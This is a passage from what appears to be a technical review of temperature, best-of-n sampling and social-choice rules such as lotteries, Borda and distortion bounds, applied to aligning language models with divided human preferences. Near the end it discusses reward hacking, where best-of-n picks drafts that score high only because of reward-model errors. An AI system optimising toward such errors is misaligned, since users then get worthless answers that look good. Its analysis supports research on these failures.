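The table shows the results at different temperatures. Distance from the survey ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1. It measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to match the survey when answers are ordered, and how much probability would have to change category when they are not. Variance measures the spread of the model's answers.

| T | Prompted model: distance | Prompted model: variance | OpinionGPT: distance | OpinionGPT: variance |
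|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.112 |

Raising the temperature brought both versions' answers closer to the survey results, but about 90% of the distance remained at T = 1.0. The prompted model's answers were still less varied than people's, while OpinionGPT often exaggerated the disagreement within a group. Higher temperatures also produced more invalid answers, especially from OpinionGPT. Williams and colleagues chose T = 0.9 as a compromise.

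A model can match the overall spread of human answers and still get the average wrong. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models, including versions of GPT 5.4, Gemini and Gemma 4, on 35 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. They read the probabilities of the permitted answers directly from the models instead of estimating them from samples, and averaged over simulated respondents. Lowering the temperature increased the error in the average answer under every prompting method. This is evidence against the common practice of using a model's most likely answer to predict public opinion.

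Raising the temperature causes a different error, because it pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%. At T = 2 these become about 15%, 26% and 59%, and the average falls from 2.75 to 2.45. If the original average was right, the model now understates support for answer 3. Abels and colleagues propose the correction

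q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) · exp(c · r(k)),

where r(k) is the position of answer k on the scale. The constant c keeps the average at its original value while T changes the spread. They chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the survey. The method works on a short list of ordered answers, and somebody has to supply the survey data.

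Other experiments found that temperature had little effect, or a harmful one. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) generated survey answers at three temperatures and found almost the same averages and spreads, although the answers of individual simulated respondents changed more. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) looked at correlations between people's scores on different psychological questionnaires. Raising the temperature 0.2 and 0.4 above each model's default moved all three models further from the human correlations. The extra randomness in each answer may have obscured the connections between a simulated person's views.

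*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) provides the clearest evidence for raising the temperature. It used Qwen-32B to repeat behavioural experiments from operations management. Higher temperatures made the model's responses more varied and brought their distribution closer to the human one. In one experiment, the model reproduced the published result only when the researchers raised the temperature above its default. These findings are compatible with the others, because raising the temperature should help when a model's answers are centred in roughly the right place but vary too little, and can make the match worse when they are centred in the wrong place or already vary too much.

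A model can match the overall population exactly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size in which 80% and 20% choose answer A. A model that reverses these figures still produces the correct overall split of 50 to 50. Williams and colleagues tested a related property, whether group differences on different questions go together in the same way for models and people. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns was only 0.16 for the prompted model and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. OpinionGPT matched people better than the prompted model did on individual questions, but worse on this measure.

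### Best-of-n and disputed answers

None of these experiments measures how best-of-n changes the shares of different viewpoints, but the travel pilot shows how little the drafts may differ. If a model names O'Hare 97% of the time, four independent drafts all name it 89% of the time, so a reward model that favoured Midway could return it in at most 11% of conversations. With 64 drafts, Midway would appear in at least one draft 86% of the time, and the reward model's ranking would almost entirely determine which airport is returned.

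Jiang and colleagues tested how reliable such rankings are when people disagree. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each item, and compared them with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores agreed less well with human ratings when annotators disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. This matters for best-of-n because it picks the draft with the highest reward, however small the margin. On a disputed question, several drafts may be about equally good but appeal to different people, and the reward model is then a less reliable guide to what those people think.

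The test used scores for existing answers, so it doesn't show which views best-of-n would favour or how the result would depend on n. Researchers could find out by recording the position in every draft and in the selected answer, then comparing both with survey results.

### How close do these experiments come to testing the axioms?

None of the survey or diversity experiments directly tests a named social choice axiom on decoded outputs. Such a test needs the preferences used in training, but the World Values Survey respondents did not label the models' training data. A mismatch with the survey could come from the annotators' views, the base policy, the reward model or the decoder.

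The training experiments with known preferences come closer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated voters with preferences over colours and tested whether a trained model returned the Condorcet winner, and Kim and colleagues measured proportionality in their models' outputs. But both teams compared training methods rather than decoding settings.

We can apply Kim and colleagues' proportionality measure loosely to the survey results. When Williams and colleagues prompted Phi-3 to answer as members of different groups, all 500 samples gave the same answer on between 6 and 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the group. An answer that never appears in 500 samples likely has a probability below 0.6%. If 20% of the group chose that answer in the survey, its share of the output would be less than about 3% of the share that proportionality requires.

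Their experiments also came close to testing neutrality. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options for half of the samples, then converted the results back to the original scale. The average answer moved by about a fifth of the scale, and both versions of the model tended to favour later options. The researchers did not relabel any ballots or retrain the model, as a strict test would require, but the result shows that a model's apparent preference can depend heavily on where an answer appears. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced the average distance from the survey by only two or three hundredths of the scale.

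A direct test would start with annotators whose full rankings the researchers know. They could train a model on those annotators' comparisons, sample it at several temperatures and values of n, and record which position each answer takes. To test monotonicity, they would move one answer up in some of the rankings, retrain the model, and check whether that answer appears less often at any setting. They would also need to repeat training with different random seeds, since a change in the output could otherwise be training noise.

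## When is picking a winner the better rule?

Whether picking a single winner is better depends on why annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer a to answer b. Answer a may be better for everyone, with each annotator having a 60% chance of noticing, or people may want different things, with 60% wanting a and 40% wanting b.

Picking the winner is the better rule when one answer really is better, because a majority vote will probably identify it. If 101 independent annotators each have a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority is right about 98% of the time. When it is right, a model that returns the majority's choice gives every user the better answer. A model that samples in proportion to the votes gives 40% of users the worse answer, however many votes are collected. If people want different things, neither answer is better for everyone, and a model that always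 returns the majority's choice gives the other 40% an answer they don't prefer every time.

### Telling noise from disagreement

A single label from each annotator is not enough to distinguish noise from real disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same comparisons as one split evenly between strong, opposing preferences. Asking each annotator the same question twice helps. In the 60-to-40 example, the two answers would match 52% of the time if the split were noise, and nearly always if it were real disagreement.

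Studies of annotators suggest that much disagreement reflects real differences in judgment rather than error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traced disagreements among experts in safety tests of mental health AI to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. A dataset can contain both real disagreement and annotator error. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduced a statistical model that estimates a separate correct answer for each subgroup while discounting unreliable annotators.

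A majority vote can be wrong even when a question has a correct answer, because annotators' errors may not be independent. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, cites the argument that the majority may systematically misjudge a statement when it targets a group that is a minority among the annotators. More votes from the same pool would then repeat the error. In that study, modelling each annotator separately did not solve the problem and widened the gap in agreement on borderline cases.

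Keeping raters' disagreement in the training data can help even if the model returns only one answer. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of handling conflicting ratings before training. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for majority vote, 0.146 for one rating chosen at random, and 0.039 for using only items on which everyone agreed. These results are evidence against discarding minority ratings, but they don't support choosing answers by lottery, since averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating.

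Annotators may also choose differently because several answers are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even a training method designed for diversity is not pluralistic if it reduces these answers to one target. A single user who needs one good metaphor loses nothing when the model picks a winner, but variety is lost across many users because they all get the same metaphor.

### What a lottery costs

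Even when disagreement is real, a lottery satisfies fewer people on average than picking the winner. Suppose 60% of people want answer *a*, 40% want answer *b*, and everyone cares equally. Always returning *a* satisfies 60% of users. A lottery that returns *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average.

Who benefits depends on whether the same people lose each time. A minority that loses every vote gets nothing from a rule that picks winners, but still gets its share from a lottery. Suppose instead that each person is in the majority on a random 60 of a hundred questions. Picking winners then gives everyone 60 answers they like, while the lottery gives everyone about 52, so everyone is worse off under the lottery. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest when the same group would otherwise keep losing.

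Another objection to a lottery is that two people in the same circumstances can ask the same question and get opposite advice, and neither could be given a reason for the difference. With a 60-to-40 lottery, this happens to 48% of pairs. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses consistency of belief as a measure of value alignment, and it tells annotators to count two responses as disagreeing if one calls something right and the other calls it wrong, whatever reasons they give. A model that sampled its position would often fail such a test by design. Defenders of lotteries can give the usual reply that both users had the same chances. That reply is convincing for a scarce good that people cannot share, but a model can give everyone the same answer.

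A user who sees only one sampled answer also doesn't learn that other people disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism requires value conflicts to be visible in the conversation, which no property of the output distribution guarantees. Halpern and colleagues list alternatives such as presenting several answers together, writing a consensus statement or following the user's stated preference. They consider sampling from a mixture of policies especially useful for creative work, where the model would otherwise keep repeating a few high-reward answers. For contested questions, an answer that describes the disagreement seems better than one that takes a fixed or random side, provided the model can write it and the reward model doesn't penalise it.

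### How many comparisons it takes to find the winner

A winner can also be easier to learn than a lottery. Kang proves an exponential bound on the loss from picking the wrong top answer (*temperature-zero regret*), so on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to bring the expected loss down to ε. The best known guarantee for the whole tilted policy requires on the order of 1/ε comparisons to bring its loss, measured by the training objective, down to ε.

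Temperature-zero regret applies to choosing by reward alone, as best-of-n does when n is large enough for the drafts to include the top answer. Despite its name, it doesn't apply to greedy decoding of the trained policy, which also depends on the base policy.

The logarithm comes from assuming that the best answer leads the second best by at least a fixed gap. If the set of possible rewards is also suitably limited, a fitted reward either picks the right winner on essentially every prompt or has an average regret above some fixed minimum. Training only has to rule out rewards that fit the comparisons noticeably worse than the true reward does, and the probability that it fails shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

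The table shows how the approximate number of comparisons needed depends on the gap, for a case with two answers, a uniform base policy and β = 1.

| Allowed loss | Winner, reward gap of 1 | Winner, least favourable gap | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,200 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 59 | 12 million | 5,000 |

With a gap of 1, picking the winner takes less than three times as many comparisons when the allowed loss is 100 times smaller. Without a guaranteed gap, the number of comparisons grows with 1/ε², which is worse than for the lottery. The least favourable gap is small enough to be hard to detect but large enough for mistakes to matter. In the first row it is about 0.04, which corresponds to a 51-to-49 split.

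Kang defends the gap assumption by noting that people can hardly distinguish answers with nearly equal rewards. This is reasonable if there is one truth, because a near tie then means that each person is nearly indifferent and choosing the wrong answer does little harm. But in a divided population, an equally small reward gap can come from a 51-to-49 split in which almost half the people strongly object to whichever answer wins.

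The theorem also requires that the true reward is among those training can fit, that annotators choose according to it, and that the fixed gap holds for every reward in that class. The five people in the colour example do not meet all of these conditions, so more data from them only makes it more certain that training will favour red, although a majority prefers blue.

Kang's simulation used six possible answers and rewards that were linear in known features. With up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fit the fall in regret better than a 1/n curve did (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale). But Kang had to try 47 candidate problems to find one in which the best answer led by at least 0.2 in all 20,000 contexts. The simulation also illustrates the result without meeting all of its assumptions, because the set of rewards that training could fit included one that tied all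 six answers. If a uniform gap is that rare with six answers, it seems unlikely across the prompts that a language model receives.

### Distortion

*Distortion* measures how much average utility a rule can lose because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people care. It is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means the rule always achieves at least a fifth of the best possible average.

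Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply this idea to preference training. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers x to y with probability

σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))).

As before, η is the reliability of people's choices. At η = 10, a person who values x 0.1 more than y picks x 73% of the time. If the difference is 0.5, they pick x 99% of the time.

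Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η = 10 and about 9% of people value answer *a* at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value *a* at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. Members of the minority care fifty times as much, but they can choose *a* at most 100% of the time. Members of the majority reject *a* in 55% of its comparisons, which exactly offsets the minority's votes. Every pooled comparison is then split 50–50, so no rule can use them to identify *a*, even though its average utility is five times that of any other answer.

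Maximal lotteries lose no more than this in the worst case. The proof of Gölz and colleagues starts by bounding the share of people who prefer x to y in terms of the average utilities U(x) and U(y):

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ η · U(x)/4 − (σ(η) − 1/2) · U(y).

Let x come from a maximal lottery and y be the answer with the highest average utility. No answer beats a maximal lottery, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. Rearranging gives

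U(best) / U(lottery) ≤ η / (4σ(η) − 2),

which is about η/2 when η is large. The argument needs the lottery to hold its own against every opponent, so it does not cover the same model at a lower temperature, where some answer may beat it.

The Borda winner has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at least about η for large η and at most the square of the maximal lottery's distortion, a bound on the order of η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper bound to about η when each person provides a full ranking, and proved the same bound for the Copeland rule.

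| η | Maximal lottery | Borda, 2025 bound | Borda and Copeland, 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

The older bound is still tighter when η is below about 3.8. Picking a winner therefore raises the guaranteed distortion only slightly when choices are noisy, to 1.17 at η = 1 compared with 1.08 for the lottery. At large η, Borda's distortion is roughly twice the maximal lottery's. Some of that gap is specific to Borda and Copeland, but Alipour and Goyal prove that every deterministic rule based on head-to-head results, with margins rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5η/8, which is a quarter more than the maximal lottery's η/2.

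Randomness alone does not guarantee low distortion. Alipour and Goyal show that the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of answers. Suppose everyone values one answer at 1 and each of 999 others at 0, with η = 1. The good answer wins 73% of its comparisons, so the Borda rule picks it. But noise spreads people's first choices across all thousand answers, so random dictatorship picks the good one only 0.3% of the time.

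A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse. Suppose η = 10 and there are three answers. Almost everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If annotators see c about 25,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted reward depends almost entirely on comparisons with c. Answer b wins slightly more of those than a does, because its few supporters nearly always choose it. If the base policy almost never writes c, a tight KL limit keeps the trained policy mostly on a and b, and training favours b even though its average utility is 500 times lower than a's. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps the η/2 guarantee under any KL limit.

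The example requires comparison data that differ enormously from what the base policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a 2026 follow-up, also co-written by Haghtalab, that describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Distortion is also a poor measure of fairness, because it depends only on averages. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so choosing either gives the same distortion, even though the first is more equal.

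### The older gap between winners and lotteries

Lotteries have a much larger advantage in the classical theory of distortion, where people rank answers exactly by utility and each person's utilities add up to one. With m answers, the best deterministic rule has a distortion on the order of m², as *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* recounts, while the best lottery's distortion is on the order of √m. For a hundred answers, m² is 10,000 and √m is 10.

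An example with ten answers shows why randomising helps. Half the people rank a first and b second, and the other half rank b first and a second. If a's supporters value all ten answers at 0.1, while b's supporters value b at 1 and the rest at 0, returning a gives an average utility of 0.05 and returning b gives 0.55. The rankings would be the same if a's supporters were the ones with the strong preference, so any rule that picks a winner from the rankings can end up with one-eleventh of the best possible average. Tossing a coin between a and b gives 0.30 in either case, which is more than half of the best possible average.

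The choice of lottery also matters. According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), random dictatorship has a distortion on the order of m^1.5, far above the optimal √m. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that if utilities can take any non-negative values, no deterministic rule has bounded distortion, and with many voters the best lottery picks an answer uniformly at random. A language model that did this would produce random text, which is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind the recommendation.

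The advantage of lotteries also depends on judging rules by their worst case. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) assumes that utilities come from a known probability distribution, and proves that for every lottery rule some deterministic rule does at least as well on average. This is because a lottery's expected utility is an average over its possible winners, so the best of those winners must do at least as well. In the example with ten answers, if either group is equally likely to be the one that cares, returning a, returning b and tossing a coin all have an expected utility of 0.30. A developer who has a credible estimate of how much people care can therefore pick a winner without losing average utility, while a developer without one can use the coin toss to protect against the worst case.

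### Why more drafts can make answers worse

So far, we have assumed that the reward model's scores accurately reflect the annotators' choices. Real reward models make mistakes, and best-of-n picks the draft with the highest score, which may be high because of a mistake.

Suppose 99% of drafts have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining 1% are worthless, but the reward model scores them above all the rest. Best-of-n returns a worthless draft whenever at least one is among the n drafts sampled.

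| Drafts (n) | Worthless answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Quality rises at first because extra drafts help the model find good answers. After about ten drafts, the growing risk of including a mistake outweighs this benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the same rise and fall is common in experiments, and notes that an ensemble of reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The problem is worst when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are fairly common. The highest scores then come mostly from errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that a KL penalty cannot remove these errors.

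Sampling from a tilted policy can be less safe than best-of-n. In the example, if the reward model scores the worthless drafts just above 1, a tilted policy with β = 4 returns them 4% of the time, the same as best-of-4. If it scores them at 3, the tilted policy returns them 99% of the time, while best-of-4 still returns them 4% of the time. Best-of-n ignores the size of reward gaps, which protects it from a few wildly inflated scores.

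Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-n with the best that any method could do using the same drafts and the same flawed reward model. They measure the reward model's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on base drafts. They also define a coverage number C, which is large when the target policy relies on answers that the base policy rarely writes. For a target that always returns one answer, C is one divided by that answer's base probability. In the worst case, every method falls short of the target by at least

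(1/4) · √C · ε.

If the base policy produces the target answer in 1% of attempts and ε = 0.05, the shortfall can be at least 0.125, no matter how many drafts the developer samples.

Best-of-n reaches the optimal rate only if n is well chosen and the target never raises any answer's base probability by too large a factor. If that factor is small only on average, best-of-n is suboptimal for expected reward even with the best choice of n. Huang, Block and colleagues replace best-of-n with a method that penalises the χ² divergence from the base policy, which grows with the square of how much an answer's probability has increased. Their method is optimal for expected reward, and beyond a certain point extra drafts barely change its performance. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

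Block also co-wrote the 2026 reply. Sriraman and Block argue that the earlier result depends on measuring success by expected reward. Missing a rare but extremely good answer can lower expected reward a lot, but it hardly affects the win rate against a typical draft, since many ordinary good answers also beat that draft. For win rate, they bound the shortfall of best-of-n by a constant times

n · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term for good answers that n drafts fail to reach),

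where ε is now the rate at which the reward model misorders two typical drafts. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. With n chosen to balance them, no method can improve on best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. Choosing that n requires some independent check of quality, because the reward model's own scores keep rising as n grows.

### Keeping several good drafts

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple variant that does not degrade as n grows. It draws n drafts, keeps the highest-scoring 1/M of them and returns one of those at random. Its error term is M · ε, which doesn't depend on n, so extra drafts only make the cutoff more accurate. In the example with worthless drafts, keeping the top tenth leads to 10% worthless answers and an average quality of 0.86 when n is very large, which is better than best-of-n achieves at any n. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman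 and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common when its decline at large n is not a concern.

Soft best-of-n also avoids relying on the single highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per decision. Moderate settings did better than always choosing the top-scoring candidate, though the paper calls the benefit modest. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of error.

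These repairs bring randomness back for a reason unrelated to representing different people, but they still affect whose preferences appear in the output. In the colour example with five people, a uniform base policy and many drafts, best-of-n almost always returns red. Keeping the top two thirds of the drafts returns red and blue about half the time each and almost never returns green. The χ² penalty has a similar effect because it makes an answer's probability rise linearly with its reward above a cutoff and gives answers below the cutoff zero probability. At one moderate penalty strength, the exact solution for the colours is 60% red, 40% blue and no green.
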